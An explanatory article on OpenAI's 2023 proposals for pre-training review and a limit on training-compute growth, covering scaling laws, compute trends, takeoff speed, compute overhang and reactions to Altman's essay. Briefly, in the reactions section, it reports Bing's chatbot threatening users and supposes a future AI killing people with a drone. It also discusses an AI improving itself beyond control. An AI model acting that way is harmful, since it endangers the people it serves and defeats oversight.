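# OpenAI's 2023 proposals to limit the growth of AI compute and capability

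## Training compute and the argument about speed in early 2023

In 2023 OpenAI twice suggested that the leading AI developers might have to agree to slow down. In February, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it might at some point be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast the computing power used to create new models grows. In May, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* raised the possibility of a collective agreement to limit the growth in capability of the most advanced AI systems to a certain rate per year.

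People still discuss these passages because OpenAI has returned to the subject. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* covers a September 2026 essay by Jakub Pachocki that Altman called important. In July, Pachocki had also signed an open letter asking the US government to pace AI development.

### What training compute measures

A language model learns by predicting each next word in an enormous amount of text and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or one multiplication. FLOP measure the amount of work, not its speed, so a slow computer running for a year can do the same number of FLOP as a fast one running for a day.

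Estimating the number is fairly simple. Running a model on one token (a word or a piece of a word) takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the adjustment afterwards takes about twice as many again. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, therefore count six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. GPT-3, the 2020 model from which ChatGPT descends, has 175 billion parameters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these figures, estimates GPT-3's training compute at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula then gives about 300 billion training tokens.

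Developers cared about training compute because more of it had reliably produced better models. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained a wide range of models and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text it has not seen. When they chose the best model size for each compute budget and supplied enough data, the loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Doubling the compute therefore lowers the loss by only about 3%, and multiplying it by ten lowers it by about 11%. The pattern mattered commercially because it held while compute grew by a factor of about a hundred million.

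OpenAI relied on the same regularity for its next major model, GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI researchers predicted the model's final loss shortly after training began, using only models with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. They also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models with at most one thousandth of its compute.

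A modest fall in a model's loss can accompany a large change in what it can do. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of test takers and GPT-4 in the top tenth. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP compared with 2.6 × 10²⁴. OpenAI withheld its own figure, citing competition and safety. The jump in exam scores may not have come from compute alone.

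Compute was a good guide to a model's average performance but a poorer guide to particular abilities. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, for example, earlier models had done worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. A limit on compute would therefore not have been the same as a limit on capability.

### How fast training compute had been growing

Estimates of how fast training compute was growing disagreed in early 2023. The oldest and best known came from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez better known as *AI and Compute*, which looked at well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time. Training compute had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Better chips explained part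 of this growth, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and from their employers' willingness to pay for them.

OpenAI took the trend as a reason to start work on safety and malicious use early. Soon afterwards, Garfinkel pointed out in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the same numbers allow a more pessimistic reading of AI progress. If compute had been growing faster than anyone realised, then each unit of compute had produced less progress than anyone realised, and growth at that pace would reach financial and physical limits sooner.

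The compute used in the largest training runs leveled off for a while. In *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) found that it doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the 2018 trend implied about ten doublings.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) then explained much of the disagreement. It covered 123 milestone systems, against 15 in the original OpenAI analysis, and found that training compute had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months since. It also separated out a group of very large models, starting in late 2015, that only big companies could afford. These models began far above the older trend and their compute then grew more slowly, so an analyst who drew one line through both groups could get a very steep slope or a nearly flat one, depending on the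 years chosen. The large-model trend was based on fewer than 20 systems, and the paper acknowledged that the apparent slowdown might be noise.

The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which the group updated on 5 November 2026, is faster again.

| Source | Published | Models and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2018 | Well-known large systems, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | about 10× |
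| Sevilla and colleagues | 2022 | Ordinary-scale models, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | about 4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2022 | Largest models, late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | about 2.3× |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× |

The gaps between these rows are larger than they look because growth compounds. Over three years, compute grows about 12-fold at the 2022 estimate for the largest models and 125-fold at the current estimate. Epoch AI gives a range of four to six times a year for the current estimate. As of July 2026, it listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 24 times its estimate for GPT-4.

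Training compute can grow across the frontier even when an individual model uses less than its predecessor. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, used less compute in pretraining (the first and traditionally largest stage of training) than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons. Chips were scarce, and continuing the earlier trend would have occupied around half of OpenAI's processors for three months. Developers had also found that extra training on reasoning after pretraining produced similar gains with much less compute.

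### Takeoff speed and compute overhang

OpenAI's February essay was mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". The essay considers both how soon AGI will arrive and how quickly AI will then go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, which is called takeoff speed. A takeoff lasting many years would give governments and researchers several chances to notice and correct a problem, while one lasting weeks might give them none. OpenAI wrote that a slower takeoff is "easier to make safe". It also thought the last stretch would probably be quick even if the takeoff began slowly, because an AGI able to do AI research could speed up its own development.

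Despite these worries, Altman said in a footnote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. Part of the reason was compute overhang, meaning existing computing power that nobody is yet using for training.

A delay could lead to a sudden jump in training compute. Suppose the largest training run today takes 10²⁵ FLOP, and companies buy enough chips each year to make a run four times larger possible. Without a ban, the largest run reaches 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and 16 × 10²⁵ after two, and people have a year to study each generation before the next appears. Now suppose governments ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP for two years while chip production continues as before. When the ban ends, a developer can go from 10²⁵ to 16 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single step. The larger system arrives at about the same date as it would have without the ban, but nobody has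 had any experience with a system trained on 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The fullest statement of this reasoning came from outside the company. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a post of June 2023 by two writers who did not fully accept the view, reconstructs it in steps:

- A gradual takeoff is safer, because safety work and regulation can keep up, and because researchers can use each generation of models to help make the next one safe.
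- A gradual takeoff is more likely if AGI comes early. Only a handful of companies were then at the frontier, all of them Western and most of them openly worried about AI risk, so they could coordinate more easily than a larger and more mixed group later on. The overhang was also plausibly smaller than it would become.
- A month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, since researchers can then test their ideas on very powerful systems.

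If all three hold, it can make sense to give up time now in exchange for time later.

The argument depends most on its second step, which is also the least certain. One reader objected under the post that takeoff speed may depend mostly on the technology. If so, a company that hurries would get AGI early without getting a slow takeoff. Another reader questioned whether the overhang has to grow at all. Advanced chips come from a fragile supply chain across several countries, and slowing chip production might be easier than slowing software development. In the example above, a ban that also held back chip production would not end in a sixteenfold jump.

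A third reader estimated the effect of a six-month pause, assuming that better algorithms and better chips contribute about equally to progress. Algorithmic progress would stop while chips kept improving, so the world would gain six months now and lose about three later. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much more valuable the later months are, which nobody has measured. Another commenter thought the post laid the argument out well but still expected most people to find it very weak and attribute it to motivated reasoning.

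The overhang argument is also a problem for OpenAI's own proposal. A limit on the growth of training compute is less strict than a ban because it lets compute increase in steps. But if the stock of chips grows faster than the limit allows, an overhang still builds up.

### OpenAI's position when it wrote the essay

OpenAI published these views while it was setting the pace for everyone else. It had released ChatGPT in November 2022, a launch that *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) credits with a significant effect on later AI research. In early February 2023 Microsoft, its main investor, launched a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology in the Bing search engine.

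When Altman wrote about outside checks before training and before release, OpenAI already had a stronger model that it had not yet announced. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, and the company made it public in March 2023, a few weeks after the essay.

OpenAI staff had been studying whether that release would speed up the race. The company used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that competition would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner, and gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work before launch. It also hired expert forecasters to predict how the launch's timing and style would affect this risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it, and that a quieter announcement would too. OpenAI launched in March anyway. The episode illustrates the problem that the February and May proposals addressed,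 which is that a developer can believe delay would help but not want to delay alone.

On paper, OpenAI was better placed than most companies to put safety ahead of revenue. It began as a nonprofit, and its for-profit subsidiary answered to the nonprofit's board, an arrangement that Fortune (2026) contrasts with those of other big technology companies. In its February essay, OpenAI emphasized that it capped investors' returns, which gave it less reason to release something dangerous for profit, and that the nonprofit could override commercial interests and even cancel what the company owed its shareholders.

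In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI had already said it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI also said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

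Unlike the 2023 proposals, this assist clause bound only OpenAI, and only if a rival that OpenAI approved of was about to win. It did not cover the situation the company was in by February 2023, when it was the leader and several others were trying to catch up. The February essay still cited the clause as evidence of good incentives. Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 leave the promise out.

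## February 2023: review before training and a limit on compute growth

OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and Beyond* on 24 February 2023. Altman spent most of it explaining why the company meant to keep releasing more powerful systems. He thought people, governments and the economy would adjust better to a gradual change than to a sudden one, and that stopping AGI development forever was neither possible nor desirable. His ideas for outside checks and collective restraint take up one paragraph near the middle. In it OpenAI made five suggestions, which differ in how firmly Altman put them and in who would have to act. ("Effort" is his word for any project trying to build AGI.)

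| Suggestion | Who would act | How important | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits before release | "efforts like ours" | "important" | Now, with details promised later in 2023 |
| Independent review before training | Not stated | "may be important" | "At some point" |
| A limit on the growth of compute for new models | "the most advanced efforts", by agreement | "may be important" | "At some point" |
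| Public standards for stopping a training run, releasing a model or withdrawing one | Any AGI effort | "important" | No date |
| Insight into training runs above a certain scale | "major world governments" | "important" | No date |

### What the five suggestions would have done

Altman hedged two of the proposals, pre-training review and the limit on compute growth. They are also the only two that could keep a developer from starting a training run. An audit happens after the model exists, a standard for stopping a run applies only once the run is under way, and government insight into a run does not prevent it. OpenAI was therefore firm only about measures that left it free to start any training run it liked.

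The audit proposal came closest to a commitment, because "efforts like ours" plainly includes OpenAI. Altman did not say who the auditors would be or whether they could block a release. Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, guessed that Altman meant ARC Evals, a new project by alignment researchers to work out how to test models for safety.

Reviewing a model before training is harder than auditing a finished one because there is no model to test yet. A reviewer would have the developer's plan, the results from earlier models and a forecast. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller models, which suggests that such forecasts can be informative, but GPT-4's unexpected result on the Hindsight Neglect task suggests that they miss particular abilities. Early review has an advantage because some dangers arise before release. Someone could steal a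 finished model, or staff could misuse it inside the company, while auditors were still examining it.

The public standards would cover when to stop a training run, when to judge a model safe to release, and when to pull a model that customers already use. Outsiders could then check whether a company followed them. Altman did not say who would write the standards.

The press most readily noticed the suggestion about governments. The Decoder put it in a headline, *OpenAI's CEO says governments should be aware of AI training "above a certain scale"*, and also reported that OpenAI would continue to publish little about its own models. These positions are compatible, since a company can tell a government what it keeps from competitors. But the suggested "insight" would inform governments about large training runs without giving them the power to block any.

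In a footnote, Altman listed several "gifts", ways in which AI had turned out easier to manage than OpenAI once expected. One was that building AGI seemed to require huge amounts of compute, so the world would know who was working on it. If that is right, outsiders could keep track of large training runs, and compute is a natural thing to limit because a very large cluster of chips is much harder to hide than a research idea.

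### How Altman worded the growth limit

OpenAI suggested that leading developers "agree to limit the rate of growth of compute". A limit on growth is looser than a ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A ceiling at that level would have held every later model to the same figure, while a limit of, for example, one doubling a year from there would have allowed 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and about 1.7 × 10²⁶ after three. Growth at Epoch AI's current estimate of fivefold a year would have reached about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP after three years, about sixteen times as much.

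The yearly doubling is only an illustration, because Altman gave neither a number nor a period. Developers could just as well have set the limit per generation of models. OpenAI first described the limit as a yearly rate in May 2023, when it was writing about capability instead of compute.

The proposed limit would apply only to compute used to create new models. A company that agreed to it could still buy any number of chips to run existing models for customers, including those behind ChatGPT.

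The limit would also apply only to "the most advanced efforts". Developers further behind could keep growing at full speed, so leaders such as OpenAI would lose some of their lead. This helps explain the word "agree", since no leader would want to accept the limit unless its closest rivals did too. Altman gave governments no part in setting or enforcing the limit.

Altman used the phrase "at some point" again later in the essay, writing that the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models could shift. OpenAI would then significantly change its plan of continuous deployment, meaning the steady release of each new generation. He counted "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms. He did not describe what would show that the point had arrived, either for this change or for the limit on compute growth. OpenAI's Charter, by contrast, gave a typical trigger for the company's promise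 to assist a rival.

### Why OpenAI thought developers might need to slow down

Altman gave the reason for a limit later in the essay, in the part about the long term. He warned that the last stretch of a takeoff would probably be quick, and wrote that coordination among AGI efforts "to slow down at critical junctures will likely be important".

OpenAI was more confident that developers would have to slow down together ("will likely be important") than that limiting compute growth was the way to do it ("may be important"). Altman did not connect the two passages, but the growth limit is the only method he described for slowing several developers at once.

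He gave two reasons for slowing. The technical reason was that a slower takeoff would be safer. A compute limit would help slow takeoff as long as progress depended mainly on compute, but would help less if AI systems were finding better algorithms.

The other reason is that society needs time to adapt. Altman wrote that slowing down might be important for this reason even if nobody needed the extra time to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. This argument for a limit would still apply to a developer that proved its model was safe, since a safe model can still put people out of work faster than they can find other jobs.

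Elsewhere in the essay, Altman wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase. Limiting the growth of compute could raise that ratio by slowing capability progress, but he also believed that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If so, a limit would slow some safety work too, and whether the ratio improved would depend on how much researchers could still learn from existing models.

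### The draft and its reviewers

Altman showed the essay to outsiders before publishing it. The acknowledgments survive in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), a copy that a reader posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. They name ten reviewers besides OpenAI's own staff:

- Kevin Scott and Brad Smith, both senior executives at Microsoft
- Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, both members of OpenAI's board
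- Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic
- Allan Dafoe, who worked on governance at DeepMind, another rival
- Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had formerly worked at OpenAI
- Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy
- Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI
- Brian Chesky, chief executive of Airbnb

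A growth limit would have needed the agreement of a few companies, including Anthropic and DeepMind. People from both read a draft, which is mildly encouraging but is not evidence that either company supported the idea.

Soares later published his comments next to the draft and final wording of the passages they addressed, leaving out some draft text at Altman's request. Several changes between the two versions correspond to points Soares had raised.

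| Draft | Soares's comment | Published essay |
|---|---|---|
| AGI should be "an amplifier of human will" | Raising everybody's power at once is not enough for a good future | "an amplifier of humanity" |
| Releasing weaker systems first would "avoid" having only one chance to get it right | It would not help with the one-chance problems he expected | It would "minimize" such situations |
| OpenAI would "significantly change our plans" if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits | Too vague | The change would be to plans "around continuous deployment" |
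| Safety and capabilities often have to advance together | Capabilities were running far ahead, and even a slightly better ratio would end in disaster | Adds that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase |

Other reviewers may have asked for the same changes, so they may not be due to Soares alone. Soares's impression was that Altman had cut and reworded sentences to make the text acceptable to people with different views, but had not changed his mind on the main disagreements.

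The sentence about slowing down at critical junctures did not change. Soares had commented that it sounded nice in principle, but that the only plan he had heard for achieving it was continuous deployment, which he did not expect to help much. He did not reproduce the sentence about pre-training review and compute growth, so it is unclear whether Altman wrote "at some point" and "may be important" from the start or softened a firmer proposal after hearing from reviewers.

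### The preference for short timelines

Altman also wrote in the footnote about gifts that many at OpenAI preferred an early AGI and a slow takeoff. The Alignment Forum copy contains this passage twice, once in the main text and once in the notes, and it repeats two other sentences as well. OpenAI's original page probably displayed all three as pull quotes (extracts in large type), which were then copied along with the text. This would have made the passage prominent even though it was a footnote.

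It is easy to miss today. Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, which preserves the start of OpenAI's page as it stood in March 2026, shows only a footnote mark at that point in the main text. In October 2025, OpenAI added a notice that the essay's description of the company's structure was out of date, but the notice did not withdraw anything about compute or takeoff.

Altman's footnote also gave easier coordination as a reason for wanting AGI early, but only his wish for a small compute overhang conflicts with his growth limit. Suppose new chips would allow the largest training run to grow fourfold each year, and developers agree to let it grow only twofold. After three years, they could train a model with eight times as much compute as the agreement permits. In the meantime, companies could use the extra chips to run existing models, then switch them to training as soon as the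 agreement ended.

The two positions are compatible if OpenAI wanted to build quickly at first and slow down later. The phrases "at some point" and "critical junctures" fit this reading, as do Altman's comments about a month after the essay in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Sam Altman* episode (March 2023). He called a slow takeoff with short timelines "the most likely good world" and said that "we optimize the company to have maximum impact in that world". He also thought that longer timelines would make a slow takeoff harder. On this view, limiting growth early would have been a mistake, even though a limit might be essential later.

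Alexander worked out a version of this strategy, though he said he was guessing at OpenAI's reasoning and doubted the result. In his version, AI systems somewhat smarter than people are manageable and useful for safety research, but vastly smarter ones are not, so the aim is to make the time between the two as long as possible. If researchers find most of the good algorithms early, further progress will require much larger computers, which take time to build and are hard to hide. If they hold back, the first very capable AI may find the missing algorithms itself and improve rapidly on the computers it already has.

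Under this argument, a late limit on compute makes sense because developers can control the pace of progress by controlling compute once it is the main constraint. The same limit would slow progress less if imposed earlier, while many easy algorithmic gains remained.

But Alexander's argument relies on a different kind of overhang from the one in the chip example. He is concerned with how much better an AI could become on the hardware it already has, whereas the chip example concerns hardware that accumulates while developers wait. Readers of the essay on the forum LessWrong disagreed about which of these Altman meant. One pointed out that if AGI arrived very soon, companies would still have plenty of room to increase their spending on compute, so in that sense the overhang would be large. The case for hurrying is weaker than the footnote suggests, because "less of a compute overhang" is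 true on some definitions and doubtful on others.

The strategy also has a downside, which Christiano, one of Altman's reviewers, had tried to estimate. Nine days before the essay, the AI safety startup Conjecture published *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), which argued that anyone who sees a serious chance of catastrophe should demand very strong evidence before speeding AI up. Christiano replied that speeding it up does less harm than it seems. He suggested that if AI improves a year faster now, dangerous AI might arrive only half a year sooner, because investment and chip production take time regardless. The world would then lose a year now and regain half a year later, which breaks even if time later is worth twice as much as time now.

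Christiano did think later time was worth considerably more than earlier time, but he judged that faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the release of GPT-3 in 2020. So someone can accept the footnote's logic and still conclude that by 2023 it was time to stop hurrying.

The other reading is that the essay is inconsistent. Altman wrote that "many of us" preferred short timelines, which implies that some at OpenAI disagreed, and Soares's account of the editing suggests that Altman adjusted the essay to suit readers with different views. One LessWrong reader also noted that OpenAI had held GPT-4 back partly to avoid accelerating the race, which did not fit a preference for speed very well.

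The first reading fits the wording better. A company can delay a release without delaying research, and in March Altman described the same preference as company strategy. But until the time to slow down arrives, it is hard to tell whether a company that is hurrying now really plans to slow down later. The essay would have been much more convincing if Altman had said what would count as a critical juncture.

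In a later interview, covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*, Altman said that OpenAI's internal technology was speeding up its own research and that he now expected "a faster takeoff than I originally thought". In March 2023 he had told Fridman that he was very afraid of fast takeoffs. A faster takeoff is a problem for the strategy of hurrying first, because it leaves developers less time to negotiate a limit once they decide they need one.

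## Reactions from February to April 2023

Altman's essay drew plenty of comment in its first two months, but very little of it was about limiting the growth of compute. Most readers argued about OpenAI's plan to keep releasing stronger models, or about whether it made sense to plan for AGI at all. Alexander quoted the paragraph containing the limit and guessed where it came from, but did not ask how a limit would work. A weekly AI newsletter quoted the same paragraph and discussed only the part about review. Only the Future of Life Institute built an argument on the growth limit, and it did so to support a different proposal.

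### The oil company comparison

Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, opened *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* with an imaginary statement from ExxonMobil. In it, the company says it cares deeply about climate change, consults leading activists, and promises to do everything they ask once climate change becomes a real threat, but it keeps selling oil until then. An environmentalist might like the tone and still wonder whether the threat will begin at one noticeable moment, and whether that moment has already passed.

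Alexander raised an objection to his own comparison between AI and climate change. Every half degree of warming does some damage, while AI may do little harm until it reaches a particular level of ability. By this argument, GPT-3 had hurt nobody, so OpenAI could perhaps build chatbots now and worry later.

He answered that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline". Alignment researchers need years of work before AI becomes dangerous, and a company that speeds up progress leaves them less time. He illustrated this with Metaculus, a forecasting website, where the expected date of superintelligence had moved from about 2043 to 2031 in roughly a year. By that forecast, the time researchers had left fell from twenty years to eight.

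Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. The figures are also hard to interpret, because forecasts move both when progress speeds up and when people learn that it was always going to be faster than they thought. If most of the twelve-year shift came from the second cause, OpenAI had done more to reveal a short timeline than to create one. It is harder to dispute that OpenAI used up some time, since even on Christiano's milder estimate, a year of acceleration brings dangerous AI about half a year closer.

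Alexander also argued that OpenAI's case for gradual release did not support the pace of its releases. If society needs time to adapt to each system, the natural plan is to release one, wait until people have adapted and researchers have learned what they can from it, and then release the next. Instead, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had come out within three months of each other, and Alexander expected GPT-4 within a few more months.

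A limit on compute growth would have pushed developers toward his slower plan, though he did not make this connection. If compute could only double each year, another eightfold increase like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take three years. At the current fivefold yearly growth, it would take less than sixteen months.

### Three arguments for hurrying first

Alexander had not asked OpenAI for its reasoning, so he reconstructed it from debates he had heard. He came up with three arguments for giving up time now in exchange for more valuable time later.

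In the race argument, a careful developer has a two-year lead over careless ones and can use it at any time. According to the argument, the developer should go at full speed until just before dangerous systems appear and then stop, which would give researchers two extra years to study the systems that matter most. If it stopped immediately, they would get those two years to study how to keep chatbots from saying offensive things.

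This only works if the lead lasts, and Alexander thought AI companies had a poor record of keeping leads. DeepMind had once believed it was building a lead, but OpenAI caught up. Google, Facebook and Anthropic then had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, and small startups soon matched its image generator, DALL-E.

Going fast can also attract new competitors. When Akash shared the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter reported that Zhu Song-Chun, a professor at Peking University, had just told a Chinese Communist Party conference that China had to go all in to beat the US to AGI. One speech is weak evidence that ChatGPT set off a national effort, but the race argument doesn't account for this kind of response.

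The case for an agreement is stronger if leads are short. A company that is two months ahead cannot slow down much by itself, even if it wants to. A limit that covers all the leaders at least keeps them in the same order.

The argument closest to Altman's growth limit is the compute argument, that using up the easy algorithmic gains early leaves later progress dependent on large computers. Alexander's main reply came from alignment researchers he had talked to. They said they already had enough work with existing models and would prefer to understand those before the next generation arrived. One thought that speeding up had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. Alexander had only a few conversations to go on, but if these researchers were typical, extra time with stronger models was less useful than the argument requires.

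The third is the fire alarm argument. Bing's chatbot had threatened users, and people laughed it off. A stronger system might do something more frightening, such as killing a few people with a drone, after which governments and scientists would take the danger seriously. It would be better for this to happen five years before superintelligence than five months before, and hurrying now might lengthen the time between the two. But Alexander noted that a government might ignore the event or make matters worse.

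All three arguments also depend on AI companies changing their behavior to use their lead for safety when releasing products would be most profitable. Alexander doubted that they would. In the February essay, Altman expressed an intention to coordinate at such a moment, but he described nothing that would force OpenAI to do so.

### Promises that look like commitments

Alexander took seriously the possibility that OpenAI was an ordinary company trying to defuse criticism. A few months earlier, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in a fraud after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, published many well-written statements about doing good. Alexander wished he had been more suspicious then. He still concluded that people worried about AI should thank OpenAI, because it had volunteered "things that look like commitments". Public opinion could enforce some of them, and courts might enforce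 others.

Alexander's example was the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI. He asked who would decide whether the project had a better-than-even chance of success, what counted as AGI, and which projects were safety-conscious. He wanted OpenAI to publish "firmer trigger-action plans" specifying in advance what would trigger each promise and what OpenAI would then have to do. In the oil comparison, the equivalent would be a legally binding promise to change course when warming passes 1.5 degrees. He left himself a reminder to check on 1 March 2024 whether anything had come of the idea.

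The growth limit was less of a commitment than the Charter clause he picked. Altman had written only that developers might one day need to agree on a limit. He had not promised that OpenAI would accept one, so a court or the public had nothing to enforce.

Alexander guessed that the paragraph referred to ARC Evals, which fits some of the paragraph's suggestions better than others. Specialists in testing models could audit a finished system and could probably help review the plan for the next one. But they could not slow several companies down at once, so his guess does not explain where the proposed limit on compute growth came from.

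He then offered a longer story, which he called "total guesswork". In his account, Microsoft released a rough version of GPT-4 as the Bing chatbot without the safety work OpenAI would have done. The bad publicity made OpenAI more receptive, and alignment researchers took the chance to present their ideas. Karnofsky had published advice for AI companies in the same week as Altman's essay. The acknowledgments slightly support the story, since both Karnofsky and Christiano had reviewed a draft, but they do not show who suggested what.

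### Soares's doubts about gradual deployment

Soares, one of those reviewers, approved of much of the essay. He wrote "hooray" beside the statement that OpenAI would act as if the risks were existential, and he praised the company's growing caution and its cap on investors' returns. After the essay came out, he worried that his praise had made his objections look minor, so he published blunter versions of them.

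Soares objected mainly to the idea that releasing a series of weaker systems makes the transition to AGI smooth. He expected sharp changes that have little to do with a company's product schedule. If an AI becomes able to improve itself and jumps far ahead in a short time, earlier experience with chatbots would not make that jump gradual. He also suspected that the theory was a rationalization for continuing enjoyable work on capabilities.

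The newsletter writer who had discussed review similarly thought that methods tuned to weak systems would mostly fail on strong ones, and that developers might not notice when a model crossed the dangerous threshold. The writer therefore considered review before training much more valuable than review before release, because if a finished model is already dangerous enough, letting people test it may itself be the disaster. This was one of the few detailed arguments at the time about the sentence containing the growth limit, and it concerned only the first half of that sentence, which was about review.

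How much these objections matter depends on takeoff speed. Some LessWrong readers defended Altman because they found a very sudden takeoff implausible. They argued that a person can know the case for it well and still plan mainly for gradual change. A critic replied that, in that case, Altman should have explained why he dismissed the danger. The criticism is fair, because Altman expected the final stages to go quickly.

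Soares also disputed the claim that safety research has to advance together with capabilities. He wrote that if capability progress stopped immediately, researchers would still have many years of useful alignment work to do, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The researchers Alexander had talked to made much the same point. If they were right, a limit on compute growth would have done little harm to safety research in the short run.

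In *Our approach to AI safety*, a post of 5 April 2023, OpenAI repeated its view that its best safety work had come from its most capable models because they follow instructions better and are easier to steer. This explains why stronger models are convenient to work with, but it does not show that researchers had run out of things to learn from existing models.

Overall, Soares thought OpenAI was probably "not on track to live up to the admirable phrases in this post" but on track to get everyone killed. He still saw some value in stating the phrases publicly, because doing so might help them take hold inside the company, but he thought only actions would count in the end.

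One commenter on Alexander's post also compared AI companies to oil companies, and wanted them to have little influence over the public debate on safety. Others replied that part of the aim is to persuade the companies, which is hard without listening to them, and that an accused industry is sometimes right, as with nuclear power. The worry about conflicts of interest applies more strongly to the growth limit than to the debate, because Altman's wording left the leading developers to set their own limit.

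### Whether an early AGI means a smaller overhang

Altman's claim that an early AGI would mean a smaller compute overhang started a discussion on LessWrong, where people used "overhang" to mean three different things.

| Meaning of overhang | What it compares | If AGI comes early |
|---|---|---|
| Room to scale up | The compute AGI needs, and the most that anyone could assemble at the time | Larger |
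| Hardware built up during a delay | The compute AGI needs, and what is available after researchers have stopped work for years | Smaller |
| Room for better algorithms | The first AGI, and the best AI that could use the same compute | Disputable |

Invented numbers make the first two easier to compare. Suppose AGI takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train, and a determined company could assemble at most 10²⁸ today. A developer that builds AGI today could immediately scale up tenfold. If AGI turns out to need 10²⁸ FLOP, the developer could not scale up further. Now suppose researchers stop work for ten years while cheaper chips raise the maximum to 10³⁰ FLOP. If AGI still takes 10²⁷, a developer could scale up a thousandfold. One reader suggested that after a ten-year delay an AGI might run on a small cluster, or even a laptop.

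Another reader pointed out that "ten-year timelines" can mean either that researchers work steadily and AGI takes ten years because it is difficult, or that they stop for ten years and then build AGI almost at once. Only the second case leaves a large stock of hardware that nobody has used for training. So Altman's remark is a reasonable argument against a long halt in research, but a weak reason to want AGI early in general. A growth limit falls between the two cases, because training continues but uses less compute than the available chips would allow.

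The reader who proposed the third meaning thought an early AGI obviously reduced this kind of overhang, probably because it would have less hardware and so better algorithms would improve it less. But researchers would also have had less time to find those algorithms, leaving more for the AGI to discover. Nobody in the discussion estimated which effect is larger.

Altman also wanted AGI early because he thought coordination would be easier. A reader who was fairly sympathetic to learning from real-world use accepted that this might be true, but only for a company working hard at coordination. ChatGPT seemed to have both brought AGI closer and intensified the race. The same reader suspected that the whole argument was a justification for what Altman wanted to do anyway.

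A later commenter noted that Altman was by then trying to raise money to manufacture AI chips, and asked why anyone worried about a compute overhang would do that. More chips give developers more room to scale up and leave a larger stock available after any delay. The fundraising is hard to reconcile with the overhang argument, but it does not prove that Altman was insincere in February 2023.

### Critics of the idea of AGI, and OpenAI's defenders

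Some critics thought OpenAI was wrong to plan for AGI. Futurism collected responses from Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University. Giansiracusa called AGI "a sci-fi marketing ploy" and expected AI to improve steadily, with no point at which it becomes AGI. Bender objected that Altman first treated AGI as hypothetical and then wrote as if OpenAI's products were steps toward it.

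Bender also argued that talk of future AGI distracts from existing harms, including loss of privacy, theft of creative work and the spread of biases, and that people needed protection from companies and governments that use AI to cut costs or avoid accountability. The growth limit, which did not apply to existing models, would have done little about these problems.

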